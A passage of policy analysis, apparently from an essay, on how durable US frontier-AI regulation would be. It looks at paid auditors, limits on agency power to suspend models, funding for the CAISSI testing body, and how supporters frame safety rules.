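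Pierson's and Patashnik's work suggests that auditors whose income depends on AI safety rules would lobby to keep them, much as pensioners defend Social Security. Few such auditors exist yet, but several bills would require developers to hire outside auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would have the government license them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute already campaigns for compulsory audits. But Anthropic's draft would let developers pay the evaluators, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An industry paid by the companies it inspects might defend the audit requirement but let the inspections weaken.

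Companies could come to defend regulation if the alternative were worse. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks because of a letter. The company's draft would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would forbid other agencies to do so. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a similar clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would make the bill's procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have stopped the June ban, since officials could have said they were concerned about foreign access. Still, a company that fears arbitrary orders has a reason to prefer a predictable law, and business power would then help preserve regulation.

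Ideational theories suggest that rules last when officials of both parties apply them as routine. CAISSI has the best chance of this, because its staff have tested models under two presidents and three names. Wiblin wants Congress to put CAISSI's funding in a bill the president cannot easily veto. The money would help less if a White House office informally directs CAISSI's work, because the next administration may then associate its staff with the previous one.

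How supporters justify a rule also affects how long it lasts. Leicht advises them to tie frontier safety to issues voters already care about, such as protecting children, because negotiators may drop a rule that stands alone. That is probably good advice for passing a law, but the link to equity in Biden's order may have contributed to the repeal of its testing requirements.
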